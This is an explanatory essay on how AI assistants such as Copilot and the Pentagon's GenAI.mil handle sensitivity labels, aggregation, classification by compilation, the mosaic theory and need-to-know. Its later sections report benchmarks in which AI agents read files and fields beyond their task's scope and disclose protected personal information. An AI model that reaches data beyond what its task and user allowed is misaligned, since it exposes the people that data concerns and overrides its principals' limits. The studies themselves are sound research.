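HR's summary page also needs a sensitivity label, and so does anything an assistant writes from it. According to Microsoft, when Copilot adds text to a document, it passes on the highest-ranking label from its sources. That label replaces a lower-ranking one, even one the user chose by hand, but never a higher-ranking one. If Copilot can't apply the label, for instance because the administrator hasn't made it available to that user, it doesn't add the text.

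Some labels don't carry over to summaries. A label on a SharePoint site or a Teams group doesn't apply to the items inside, so a summary of messages from a team labelled "Confidential" shows no label. Copilot also doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats. If Halden's directors discuss the factory sale in the chat of a protected meeting, a summary of that chat has no label and no protection against copying. The label on a meeting invitation covers the agenda but not the time or the guest list, which might include a bidder's lawyers.

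There is a similar gap for data that companies connect to Copilot from outside Microsoft 365, because Copilot Chat ignores any labels or encryption on it. Microsoft expects this to matter little because such data rarely has either, but it names its own Power BI reports as an exception. A company that keeps pay figures in Power BI should check this before connecting it to Copilot.

Summaries also reach people who can't open or copy the source. Microsoft's *Sharing with Copilot summary* (2025) announced that people sharing a file could attach a Copilot summary, and extended this from Word to PowerPoint, Excel, PDF and protected files, "preserving your sensitivity labels". The announcement doesn't explain whether the label restricts what a recipient can do with the summary. Suppose the company secretary shares the encrypted board paper with the analyst but withholds EXTRACT, the right to copy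 its contents. Copilot can still summarise the paper for him because he has full rights to the file. If the summary arrives as ordinary text, she can copy the asking price from it. He should read the summary before he sends it, or share the file without one.

In Microsoft Teams, Channel Agent posts answers that the whole channel can read, but it checks only the permissions of the person who asked. Microsoft warns the person asking and lets administrators turn the agent off.

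Inheriting the highest label is cautious, but it protects too much. Suppose the analyst asks for a note on canteen costs, and the search brings in one page from a "Highly Confidential" file that contributes nothing to the answer. The note becomes "Highly Confidential", and so does the next document that draws on it. Security researchers call this label creep, and Halden's staff could eventually respond to it by lowering labels without thinking. The rule also prevents summary-only access from working, because an average salary is meant to be less sensitive than the individual salaries but would inherit their label. Occasionally the inherited label is too low, since a collection can be more sensitive than any item in it.

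The alternative is to judge what the summary contains or depends on. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how much information about a passage shows in the output. In outline, the method makes small changes to the model's internal representation of the passage and calculates how much the likely output changes. If the output hardly changes, the system could disregard that passage's label. But a faint influence can still be decisive. *Sightline* (2026) points out that merging all the labels never misses a flow of information, while any method that drops some of them may. It argues that such a method is reliable only if its miss rate is also reported. Reading the finished text is no substitute, as Fairoze and colleagues' test with stored personal facts showed.

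*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a safer compromise from earlier research. The system identifies which inputs influenced an answer, then has the model rewrite the answer using only those inputs. The new answer is about as useful and can carry a lower label, because the confidential file was not in the input the second time. This would solve the canteen note problem but wouldn't help with the pay averages, which depend on every salary.

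A person has to decide in those cases. Halden could keep the highest label as the default and let only the source's owner lower it, after reading the finished text. HR would check the 40 averages against last year's for differences that expose one person, approve them once, and save them as a separate file with a lower label. The analyst's assistant could then use that file freely, and any request for a new average would go back to HR.

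## Collections more sensitive than their parts

HR can approve 40 pay averages because it knows which figures it is releasing, but nobody approves the set of files an assistant combines to answer an ordinary question. Suppose a buyer at Halden's smaller factory, who knows nothing about the possible sale, asks Copilot whether to renew a three-year steel contract. Copilot finds a surveyor's visit in a shared calendar, a notice that the site has stopped hiring, and an email declining to extend the forklift lease. All staff can open these, and none has a sensitivity label, so the answer has none either. But if the answer mentions all three items, the buyer can probably guess that the directors plan to sell or close the factory.

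Governments worried about this long before companies did, because a military secret often consists of many facts that aren't secret on their own. In 1996 the National Computer Security Center, an arm of the US National Security Agency that set standards for secure computers, published a review of the problem. *Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems*, by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, covers databases that hold information at several levels of secrecy, but its definitions also suit an office full of documents.

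### Inference and aggregation

Ashby and colleagues treat inference as the problem of preventing authorised users from working out unauthorised information. In aggregation, a collection is "explicitly considered to be classified at a higher level" than the items in it, so aggregation exists only where somebody has made a rule about a collection. Officials often make such rules to prevent inferences, which readers can make whether or not anyone has thought about them. The buyer's guess is an inference, and Halden has no aggregation rule that would have prevented it.

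The computer scientist Dorothy Denning gave inference a formal definition. For any user, divide the data into a set VISIBLE, which the user may see, and a set INVISIBLE, which the user may not. Let KNOWN be everything the user actually knows, from earlier answers or from outside. There is an inference problem if

KNOWN ∩ INVISIBLE ≠ ∅

In other words, the user knows at least one thing from the forbidden set. An access control list determines what is in VISIBLE but doesn't limit what the user can add to KNOWN by reasoning.

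Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer called a set of data closed if it already contains everything that someone could infer from its members. A level of access is safe only if the set of all answers available at that level is closed. At Halden, the set of files open to all staff isn't closed, because someone could infer the sale from those files together, and the set doesn't already contain it. No single file implies the sale, so a check of one file at a time would find nothing wrong.

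Inferences also differ in strength. Researchers at SRI, a research institute, distinguished between a strict logical proof of the secret, a proof that requires the reader to assume further facts, and a conclusion that is merely more likely than the owner can accept. The buyer's conclusion is of the third kind, because the surveyor might have come to look at the roof.

Many researchers made the problem manageable by assuming that users knew only what was in the database. Ashby and colleagues thought this unrealistic. They listed eleven kinds of information a person might use in an inference, only seven of which are in the database. The other four are specialist knowledge, common knowledge, common sense and what the data means to people in the business. They reported that a general solution was impossible because no system can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning.

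In 1996 the user had to supply those four things. A language model supplies much of this itself, including the common knowledge that a firm planning to stay in a factory usually extends the lease on its forklifts. A post on a Canisius University blog describes the resulting difficulty for military databases. Older inference programs followed a fairly short list of human-written rules, so a reviewer could check that the rules would not produce anything classified, but a language model has no such list.

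### Linked facts and long lists

Ashby and colleagues divide aggregation into two types. In *data association*, the link between different facts is sensitive. An employee's name and a salary figure may each be harmless, but the owner wants to protect the fact that this person earns that salary. Similarly, everyone may know that a company and a government agency exist, while the contract between them is secret.

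In *cardinal aggregation*, a large number of records of the same type is more sensitive than the individual records. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Another is a list of failed circuits in a communications network. Knowing about one or two failures is of little use to an enemy, but the full list may show where one more failure would bring down the network.

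A database designer can protect a link by storing it separately. To hide salaries, the designer moves the salary column from the employee table to a second table with a higher security label. Staff can still look up names and departments, but only people cleared for the second table can connect a name to a salary. This works because the link exists in one place, where software can control access to it. It works much less well for documents. If a manager at Halden writes in an email that she had to offer the new engineer £58,000, the link now exists outside the pay system, and an assistant can find it for anyone with access to the email.

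Storing the records separately doesn't help with the telephone book, because every entry is the same kind of thing and staff need to look up entries all day. Someone has to decide how many entries are too many. Ashby and colleagues show how hard this is with an invented technology company that wants to hide which critical technologies it works on. The company classifies the full list of its employees' degree subjects because the list might reveal a great deal, even though one employee's subject reveals nothing. They then ask which parts of the list should also be classified: "Ten employees? Ten percent of the employees? All employees with blue eyes?"

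The number of items in a collection may also be the wrong test of its sensitivity. The US Army once treated information about each of its units as unclassified and the list of all units as classified. If the purpose was to hide the Army's fighting strength, a much shorter list of only the combat units would reveal it. A list of communications units might also reveal it to a reader who knows how many of them an army needs.

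Some researchers considered rules of this type fundamentally unsound. Officials made them anyway, because it was impractical to treat every telephone number as a secret and risky to publish the book. Ashby and colleagues list several controls that researchers had proposed. For a staff directory, they would work roughly like this:

| Control | What it would do | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed views | Let staff look up one colleague at a time | Someone can look up every name in turn |
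| No free-form queries | Let staff choose only from approved searches | It blocks legitimate work that needs an unusual search |
| Audit | Record searches so that a security officer can look for heavy users | The officer finds out after the person has the list |
| Storing everything at the highest level | Let only people cleared for the whole directory open any of it | Many staff need a higher clearance, or someone has to release entries by hand |
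| Classifying some entries | Leave gaps so that the remaining entries don't reveal the total | Staff can't reach the missing colleagues |
| Detecting aggregation | Count what each user has received and stop at a limit | Someone has to choose the limit, and users can pool their entries |

An assistant weakens several of these controls. It can look up every name in turn, however tedious that would be for a person, and it is designed to take free-form questions. Auditing becomes harder because an employee's innocent question may cause the assistant to read dozens of files, which once would have looked suspicious. Storing everything at the highest level is the only control in the table that doesn't depend on how people search, and it is also among the most expensive.

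### Classification by compilation

The US government may classify a collection of items that are individually unclassified, which is usually called classification by compilation. Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, allows this when the collection reveals an association or relationship that the individual items do not, and that relationship meets the order's normal standards for classification.

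Under the normal standards, an official with authority to classify must determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of the order's categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources. A collection doesn't qualify just because it is large. Under the second condition, officials can't use the rule to classify a collection for a fact that one of its pages already states.

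The Mack Institute at the Wharton School gives the example of a satellite image of a field, which may need no classification. If someone attaches the date, time, location and details of the satellite's orbit, the result may be highly classified, even though each addition was unclassified on its own. Presumably the combination shows what the satellite can see and when.

Only an original classification authority, an official with the power to classify information in the first place, can decide that a compilation is classified, either case by case or in written guidance. The person who compiles the items usually doesn't have this authority. Under the regulation that implements the order, staff mark each unclassified paragraph "(U)" and the whole document with the higher level. They must also include clear instructions on when the paragraphs together are classified and when they aren't.

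These markings were sensible for paper documents, because the paragraphs and the instructions were in the same folder. An assistant that retrieves passages could separate them. It might find four paragraphs marked "(U)" and miss the instruction on the first page. If it then combines the four in an answer, every label it has read indicates that the result is unclassified.

The problem is worse when no official has ever seen the combination. Copilot gives an answer the highest label among its sources, so an answer drawn from unclassified sources would always be labeled unclassified. This method can preserve a decision someone has already made about a document, but a compilation needs a new decision.

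### More combinations than reviewers

The obvious remedy is to review a combination of data before anyone makes it. Under the Department of the Army's *Data Aggregation Framework* (2025), an office that joins two datasets must identify the risks, assess them, decide how sensitive the combined data is, check the planned uses against the protections, put the protections in place and review them every year. It may need to consult classification authorities and specialists in operations security, cybersecurity, records and privacy. If they disagree about how sensitive the result is, the question goes to an Army-wide board.

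That is a reasonable amount of work for joining a personnel database to a supply database, which an office might do twice a year, but it is impossible when an assistant joins documents whenever somebody asks a question. A collection of n documents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so a modest collection of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. A reviewer who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about four years for the pairs and nearly 1,400 years for the triples. Adding one more document would create 1,000 new pairs and 499,500 new triples.

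These figures exaggerate the task, because nearly all the combinations are harmless and a sensible reviewer would start from the secret and ask which documents could reveal it. That method could still have missed something in the buyer's case. The company secretary would probably have thought of the board papers and the surveyor's report, but he might never have heard about the forklifts. An assistant also narrows the combinations, because it retrieves documents that bear on the same question, and those are the most likely to reveal something together.

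The Department of the Army also offers a shortcut in which a system's owner certifies once a year that the existing security approval addressed the same issues and that controls are in place. This may be enough for a database with a fixed set of reports. With an assistant, an annual certificate can cover the software and its authorized users, but it can hardly cover the combinations of information those users will request in the coming year.

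### GenAI.mil

The largest known test of these rules is GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's platform for giving its workforce access to commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed in August 2026.

GenAI.mil grew very quickly. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, counted 80,000 AI users in December and 1.5 million in June (DefenseScoop, 2026). More than 1.7 million people had used the platform by the end of August (Military Times, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, 2026), and in September it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). The department has a little over 3 million personnel.

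They may use it for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that law or policy requires staff to safeguard. Maintenance schedules, contract details and travel plans can be CUI. An official might classify this sort of material by compilation, since each item is unclassified but already somewhat sensitive.

According to the Marine Corps' *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform* page, users can upload PDF, Word and text files, and the assistant retrieves passages from them to write its answers. It can also search the web, carry out longer research tasks and keep old conversations. The page suggests comparing several documents as a typical use. The Marine Corps banned personal data from the platform in January 2026, but since late November its guidance has permitted 36 categories of it, including names, ranks, positions and duty addresses. These details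 are routine for one Marine, but collected for a whole regiment they form a directory of its members.

The retrieval that the Marine Corps describes still works only on documents the user provides, so a person has to choose them, which Halden's buyer never did. But the Marine Corps lists a connection to its own data sources among the planned features. Elsewhere in the department, the War Data Platform already combines logistics, finance, personnel and readiness data on a large scale, according to *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026), a set of slides from the Defense Standardization Program. In June 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, moved a policy search tool from that platform to GenAI.mil.

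One early success shows why people in the department want this. According to Military Times, the department told Congress in May 2026 that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. The work would traditionally have taken a much larger staff six to nine months. Nothing suggests that the order revealed anything it shouldn't have, but nine people in a hurry have fewer chances to notice that a draft has become too revealing than a large staff working for months.

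### Warnings without a known incident

In early 2024 Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo led Task Force Lima, a temporary Pentagon group that studied how the military should use generative AI. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* reports that an audience member asked him whether language models might combine unclassified data into something classified. About five people had already asked him that day. Lugo replied that he couldn't officially call it a problem yet but could "theorize pretty confidently", since unclassified data could already add up to classified information before generative AI. He worried about the speed of the models and the amount of information they could reach.

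He gave the example of small operational details that together show where a unit will be and when. Maintenance manuals could contribute as well. He also noted that a model might produce something that looks like a secret but is false, a possibility people often forget. At the time, his group was writing a classification guide for language models.

The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) warned users of an earlier military assistant that aggregation by generative AI could make data more sensitive. It told them to consider the cumulative effect of what they entered, including the "risks of classification by compilation". The advice is correct but hard to follow, because a supply clerk can't see what a classification authority would see in 30 delivery notes. DefenseScoop reported that when the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, it had not yet issued comprehensive guides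 or formal training beyond a ban on uploading personal data.

Ross Coffman, a retired Army lieutenant general, repeated the warning in February 2026 to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances. He said that combining several sources of CUI can raise the result to Secret or higher, and that language models make this possible "in an unclassified medium". Coffman is president of Forward Edge-AI, a technology company, so he has some commercial interest in the subject. He also claimed that anything placed in a commercial model "becomes accessible to all", which is an exaggeration, but his point about combining sources doesn't depend on that claim.

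Coffman was commenting on a senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency who had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public AI service. Security software flagged the upload. This was an ordinary case of putting documents in the wrong place, and nobody suggested that combining them had made them classified.

There seems to be no public record of an assistant turning unclassified documents into a classified compilation. This is only weak reassurance, because the department would have good reason to keep such an incident secret. Describing it would point to the combination. The user might not notice the incident either. Nothing in an answer about fuel deliveries would show that it was classified, and the only person who could recognize this has probably never seen the answer. For now, the warnings are based on reasoning and on experiments such as those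 that re-identified people from anonymous text.

### Rules about input

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the US National Archives, oversees the rules on classified information and controlled unclassified information (CUI) across the government. Its March 2026 guidance on using both with AI, Notice 2026-01 (ISOO, 2026), prohibits staff from entering either into an AI system that is "Internet-enabled", connects to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or otherwise connects to environments without the right approval. It also advises agencies to involve their information, security and classification officials in deciding what a system may hold.

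Read literally, the ban on internet-enabled systems would stop anyone from entering CUI into GenAI.mil, because it can search the web. ISOO presumably meant to ban only connections to unapproved environments, as the word "otherwise" implies, but it should have said so explicitly.

The rest of the notice mainly describes types of AI system. An open system keeps learning from its users and surroundings, and a closed one doesn't change until its developers change it. An "asymmetric" system takes in outside information but doesn't pass on what the user tells it. ISOO says asymmetric systems are common in organisations that have to protect their data.

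These categories help an agency decide whether its secrets could get out through the system, but they are little help with compilation, which can happen inside a system that leaks nothing. An asymmetric system is well suited to compilation because it can combine an agency's protected documents with the public web.

ISOO's notice doesn't mention compilation, but section 1.7(e) still applies because the notice requires agencies to comply with all of Executive Order 13526. The notice's specific instructions concern what people enter, and in a compilation every item they enter is permissible. Suppose an Army planner uploads 20 unclassified files to an assistant approved for CUI and asks for a summary of a unit's movements. If a classification authority would classify the summary, the planner has followed the rule on input but now has classified information on a system that isn't approved to hold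 it. Checking the files could not have prevented this, because the system created the classified information after they were uploaded.

By November 2026 ISOO had issued further notices on declassification, security equipment, lock combinations and the management of CUI. None of their titles concerns AI or compilation.

Running the assistant on a network approved for classified information would partly solve the problem, because any classified answer would appear on a system allowed to hold it. The Marine Corps lists higher classification levels among GenAI.mil's planned features. This approach is the old control of storing everything at the highest level, and it has the same drawbacks. Staff without clearances couldn't use the assistant, and someone would have to release each harmless answer by hand before it could go to a supplier or a local fire department.

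### The mosaic theory

The US government has also withheld documents from the public because of what they could reveal in combination. Lawyers call this argument the mosaic theory: a harmless item can be worth protecting because an enemy could combine it with others, like tiles in a mosaic. A federal appeals court used the image in *Halkin v. Helms* in 1978, when opponents of the Vietnam War sued over government surveillance. The judges accepted that even confirming whether an agency had intercepted the plaintiffs' messages could help a foreign power, and they mentioned computers as part of the reason.

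The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* in 1985. John Sims and Sidney Wolfe had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask who had carried out research for MKULTRA, a CIA programme of the 1950s and 1960s on controlling human behaviour. The CIA refused to name many of the researchers and their institutions, and the Court upheld the refusal. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that foreign intelligence services are skilled at working out a source's identity from seemingly unimportant details, so even the name of a university might lead them to the researcher.

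The Court decided the case under a statute that protects intelligence sources, not under the rule on compilation. The difference between that rule and the mosaic theory matters for assistants. Under section 1.7(e), an official has the whole compilation and must identify what it reveals, while under the mosaic theory, the agency has one piece of information and argues that somebody else may have the others.

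In "The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act" (*Yale Law Journal*, 2005), David Pozen accepted that the theory's basic idea was valid. But he objected that agencies, especially after the attacks of 11 September 2001, applied it in ways that were "unfalsifiable" and open to abuse. Almost any document could be the missing piece of some mosaic, and the person requesting it can't show otherwise, because the agency need not describe the finished picture or say who has the other pieces. He argued that judges should examine such claims more strictly.

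In 2003 a federal appeals court let the Justice Department withhold the names of hundreds of people it had detained after the September 11 attacks. The department argued that a complete list would help terrorists work out how the investigation was proceeding, even though the detainees were free to identify themselves. Judge David Tatel dissented, saying the majority had deferred too readily to the government.

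AI strengthens the government's argument that records can be more sensitive together than apart. Simmons, a statistician at the Department of Homeland Security, argues in her graduate thesis, *Leaving the FOIA Window Open*, that Congress designed the Freedom of Information Act for paper. She says requesters can now use AI to combine large digital releases and rebuild sensitive law-enforcement databases. Agencies generally can't ask who a requester is or what they want the records for. Simmons would amend the Act to account for aggregation and inference.

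She is probably right that records have become easy to combine, but this is equally true of every record. If that were enough to justify withholding a record, an agency could refuse to release a list of its car parks. Pozen's objection therefore becomes more pressing as the models improve.

### Testing a secrecy claim

The same models might also let judges test an agency's claim that a document would complete a mosaic, which they could not do in 1985. Lawfare, a website on national security law, suggests that foreign governments could use the models to infer the redacted text in an opinion from the court that supervises foreign surveillance. Someone could therefore give a model the document the agency wants to withhold and check whether it completes the mosaic.

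A fair test would have the model try to work out the protected fact twice, first with only the public record and then with the disputed document added. If it succeeds in 4 of 100 attempts without the document and 61 of 100 with it, the document clearly contributes something, and the agency has measured that contribution instead of predicting it. If it succeeds 60 times without the document and 61 times with it, withholding the document protects very little, although the agency may still object to confirming the answer officially.

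A result of 4 and 4 is harder to interpret. It suggests that the document is harmless, but a foreign intelligence service may have other pieces that the tester lacks, and next year's model may succeed where this one failed. A test can therefore support a mosaic claim much better than it can refute one. The test doesn't fully answer Pozen, because an agency that fails it can still say that the enemy knows more. But the failure gives a judge a reason to ask why the agency couldn't produce the mosaic itself, with all its own files and a good model.

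A tester who knows the secret can lead the model to it through the wording of the question, so someone who doesn't know it should write the instructions. As in the re-identification experiments, the tester should also count wrong guesses and allow for what the model learned in training. A judge would have to examine the results in private, since a successful test produces the information the agency wants to hide.

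Governments have run such tests with people. From 1964 to 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no access to nuclear secrets to design an atomic bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. The laboratory could hardly have repeated a three-year experiment for every disputed document, but an agency could run a model on a file overnight.

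Halden could use the same approach without a judge. Before the directors discuss the sale again, the company secretary could borrow HR's idea of a test account, give it an ordinary buyer's permissions, and ask Copilot whether to renew the steel contract, hire an apprentice or repaint the canteen. If an answer hints at closure, he can follow its citations to the calendar entry and the email about the forklifts, and restrict one of them. This test would have led him to the forklift email before the buyer found it, but he can test only the questions he thinks of.

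## Need-to-know

If the company secretary restricts the email about the forklift lease, he has to decide who may still read it. The obvious answer is anyone who needs it for their work. Governments call this principle need-to-know, and the US government defines it in the same executive order that allows classification by compilation.

### A decision about one person and one task

Executive Order 13526 describes need-to-know as a determination that a prospective recipient "requires access to specific classified information" to perform or assist in a lawful and authorised government function. Somebody has to make this determination for each recipient before they receive the information. It covers specific information, so it can't extend to a whole network or to everything marked Secret. The recipient must require the information, not just find it useful, and must need it for a task they are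 authorised to do, which rules out curiosity.

A clearance is a separate decision from need to know. Under the order, a person can have access only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. People usually use "clearance" to mean the first condition. It means the government trusts someone in general, but it doesn't entitle them to any particular document. An agency can waive the need to know for a historian, who has no government function to perform, if it takes steps to protect the information.

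An access control list is even further from need-to-know. It records that somebody once decided to let a person or group open a file, but it doesn't record a task, so the permission can't expire when the task ends. Halden's analyst will still be on the list for the investigation report after she finishes her budget.

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the task matters. It uses an invented clinic with 105 documents, each requested by 24 people. The paper's policy released most documents only to someone who had a suitable role, such as doctor, and was assigned to the patient or employee concerned. It allowed 259 of the 2,520 requests. In another 367, the requester had a suitable role but no such assignment, so checking only roles would have allowed more than twice as many requests.

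The order also defines access as the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of information. By that definition, all 900 of Halden's employees have had access to the 2019 project folder for seven years, whether or not they opened it. Suppliers are therefore right that an assistant gives employees no new access. The project's manager should have decided who needed the folder when he set its permissions. He didn't, and the firm relied on someone deciding later, when a colleague asked.

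### Asking the holder

An older Department of Defense regulation places the decision about need-to-know on whoever has authorised possession or control of the information, "and not on the prospective recipient". Under Army guidance, holders should verify a colleague's need-to-know, clearance level and signed agreement before sharing anything, and should not take the colleague's word about the clearance.

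Companies seldom write such rules down, but their staff often behave in a similar way. If the analyst had wanted to know what it costs to close a building before Halden bought Copilot, she would have phoned the manager of the 2019 warehouse project. He would have asked why, then emailed her a table of lease and removal costs, perhaps adding that they were out of date. The folder also contains his notes on which warehouse staff were too ill to move to another site, and he would have left those out without much thought.

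Now she asks Copilot about the factory's budget, and the search may return both the table and the notes, because both concern closing a site. The search selects passages that match her question, whether or not she needs them. The notes are highly relevant to the cost of a closure, but she can prepare the budget without them. Nobody asks why she wants the information, and the former project manager, who could have judged what she needed, doesn't know that she asked.

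But the people holding information were never a dependable safeguard. A director who phoned the same manager would probably have received the whole folder. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, who maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit, was at the centre of a leak of classified documents. Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force's inspector general partly blamed staff who confused access to a classified system with a need to know what was on it. The inspector general found that computer specialists needed access to the system for maintenance but didn't need the intelligence on it. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

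### Whose need counts

An assistant answering one question may read a few passages, but an agent preparing the whole budget may work through dozens of steps, choosing each file based on what it found in the previous one. It could open the investigation report to estimate a settlement, check the estimate against sick-leave calendars, and then search the supervisor's emails for similar complaints.

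It makes sense to ask what the agent needs to know as well as what the analyst does, because text that an agent has read can affect whatever it writes next, including messages to other people. The analyst's need alone would be enough if the agent were only her tool and nobody learned anything until she read its output. An agent has no job of its own, so its need can only come from her job, and it will often be narrower than hers. If HR has already estimated the settlement at £30,000, the agent can put that figure in the budget without opening the report, although the analyst is allowed to read it.

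A good result doesn't show that an agent stayed within its authority. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to reach a goal in one way doesn't necessarily cover another, and that an agent can finish a task after exceeding the authority its user gave it. For example, the agent could produce an excellent budget for the analyst after reading four files it didn't need.

### Reading more than the task needs

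*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, June 2026) measured how often agents read information they don't need for a task. Its 1,182 tasks covered 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and human resources, and agents had working tools to search invented records. None of the users was malicious, no document contained hidden instructions, and an agent could always finish without reading anything unnecessary.

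The team set a minimum scope for each task before testing any agent. An item was in scope only if the agent couldn't complete the task correctly without it. Information that only confirmed an answer or added context was out of scope, which makes this standard about as strict as "requires" in the executive order. An agent acquired too much if a search it ran or a file it opened gave it sensitive personal information outside the scope, even if none of that information appeared in the answer.

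The tasks tested for seven kinds of excessive access. An agent might open an unrelated file in the same folder, a file whose name indicated that it contained passwords, or a detailed spreadsheet when the user had asked for the Word report of the same name. It might retrieve records from the wrong dates, request every field in a record, or open a file despite a confidentiality warning. It might also collect evidence for a sensitive conclusion, such as purchases suggesting that a customer was pregnant. In one task, a user wanted two laboratory results. Claude Sonnet 4 could have requested only those fields, but it requested the full record and received the patient's national identity number and home address.

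After each task, the team disabled the agent's tools and asked it a pointed question about the protected information.

| Agent's model | Tasks completed | Tasks in which it acquired too much | Tasks in which it disclosed protected information when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.3% | 10.6% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 16.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.5% | 18.4% | 29.6% |
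| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.0% | 21.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 27.8% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 46.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% |

The figures in the last column are higher partly because agents sometimes disclosed a protected fact when the test had detected no excess reading. This happened in 13% of tasks on average, so the middle column is the better measure of need-to-know.

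Agents that completed more tasks generally acquired more information, but GPT-5.1 was an exception. It completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and acquired unnecessary information less than half as often, so an agent evidently doesn't have to read that widely to be useful.

An analyst who checked only the finished work would miss most of the excess. In nearly two-thirds of the tasks where Claude Sonnet 4 acquired too much information, its answer disclosed none of the protected information. Telling agents to protect listed categories, such as health and financial records, lowered GPT-5.1's rate of excess from 20.6% to 11.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48.2% to 36.5%, but all five agents that received the instruction still had more than half their original rate.

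The strict scope probably makes the agents look worse than they would to a reasonable manager. A careful accountant checks a figure against a second source, and this test would count that as excess if the second source contained somebody's medical details. All ten models also date from 2025 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues recommend that in a real organisation the owner of the work and someone responsible for the data should set the agent's scope, rather than the agent itself.

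### The 44 marked cases

In 44 of the tasks, the sensitive text was marked with a label such as "CONFIDENTIAL", the role allowed to see it, and an instruction not to share it. Only three of the ten agents, GPT-5.1 and the two smallest Llama models, disclosed less in these tasks than in the rest, by six to eight percentage points. Five disclosed more, by four to eleven points, and the other two hardly differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, disclosed protected information in 61.4% of the marked cases and 51.5% of the rest.

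These differences are tiny in absolute terms. One case moves a rate by 2.3 points, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase amounts to about four cases. The paper's conclusion states that markers worsen leakage, but according to its appendix, the comparison can't show that the markers caused anything, because the marked and unmarked tasks were different tasks.

The acquisition rates suggest the same caution. Qwen3 30B acquired too much in 34.1% of the 44 marked cases and 20.6% of the others. An agent would normally see the marker only after acquiring the protected text that contained it, when it was too late to affect the decision. The marked tasks probably differed in some other way that made excess reading more likely. Still, most of the agents showed no sign of heeding the marker, which is a reason not to rely on a warning inside a document.

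In another 163 tasks, the warning was in the file's name and description, where an agent could see it before opening the file. In one, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4 about a clinical trial's compliance status. The model also opened a file called "confidential_assessment", which revealed that a participant had wanted to leave the trial and that someone had persuaded them to stay.

### Contextual integrity

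Need-to-know is mainly about the recipient's task. The person the information is about may care about other things, such as what HR promised her when she gave it. In 2004 Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of technology and ethics, proposed a broader test called contextual integrity. Under this test, a flow of information is appropriate if five things fit the norms of the setting: who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as "in confidence".

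Suppose the complainant at Halden's smaller factory told HR about her back injury in confidence. Workplace norms allow HR to tell the company's doctor. If Copilot tells the analyst, the subject and type of information are the same, but the recipient is different and the terms on which she shared it no longer hold. The analyst might have a need to know, because the injury could affect the settlement. Telling the analyst would still break those terms, so HR would do better to send only the estimated cost.

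The theory doesn't supply the norms. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that laws don't always match the norms people live by, and that surveys of individual preferences can miss what a community considers right. Thornton and colleagues give the example of American health-privacy law, which limits who may see a medical record but doesn't specify which nurse in a clinic should see a particular patient's.

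The best recent workplace test of whether models apply these norms is *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included Microsoft researchers. In each of 125 invented scenarios, an agent had to find material and send a message to someone, such as a manager, a colleague or an outside partner. Normally, four of the available items were essential to the message and four were inappropriate for that recipient. The team measured the share of essential items the agent conveyed and how often it disclosed at least one inappropriate item.

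All nine models made frequent mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate of inappropriate disclosure, at 15.8% of scenarios, but it conveyed only 53.1% of the essential items. Grok-3 conveyed 95.0% of them but made an inappropriate disclosure in 50.9% of scenarios. GPT-5 balanced the two better, conveying 93.0% of the essential items and making an inappropriate disclosure in 27.8% of scenarios. Agents disclosed more in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates. When users pressed GPT-5 to be thorough and listed places to look, its rate of inappropriate disclosure nearly doubled, and it conveyed slightly fewer of the essential items.

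Asking GPT-5 to consider the sender, the recipient and each item before writing only reduced its rate to 22.1%, and the share of essential items fell to 84.9%. A language model generated most of the scenarios and another judged the results, though human reviewers agreed with the judge 83% to 91% of the time. The models are about a year old or more, and the trade-off may shrink with newer ones, but within the GPT-4.1 family the larger models disclosed more.

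Thornton and colleagues tested models on a task closer to the old holder's job. They gave six models, one in two settings, the clinic's documents and asked them to write the labels that would determine who could see each one. The models assigned the right sensitivity level to 78–86% of the documents and the exact list of permitted roles to 23–80%. Under GPT-5.4's labels, the system wrongly released documents in nine of the 2,520 requests and wrongly refused 100. Repeating the same labelling task five times changed 13 to 124 of the decisions, depending on the model.

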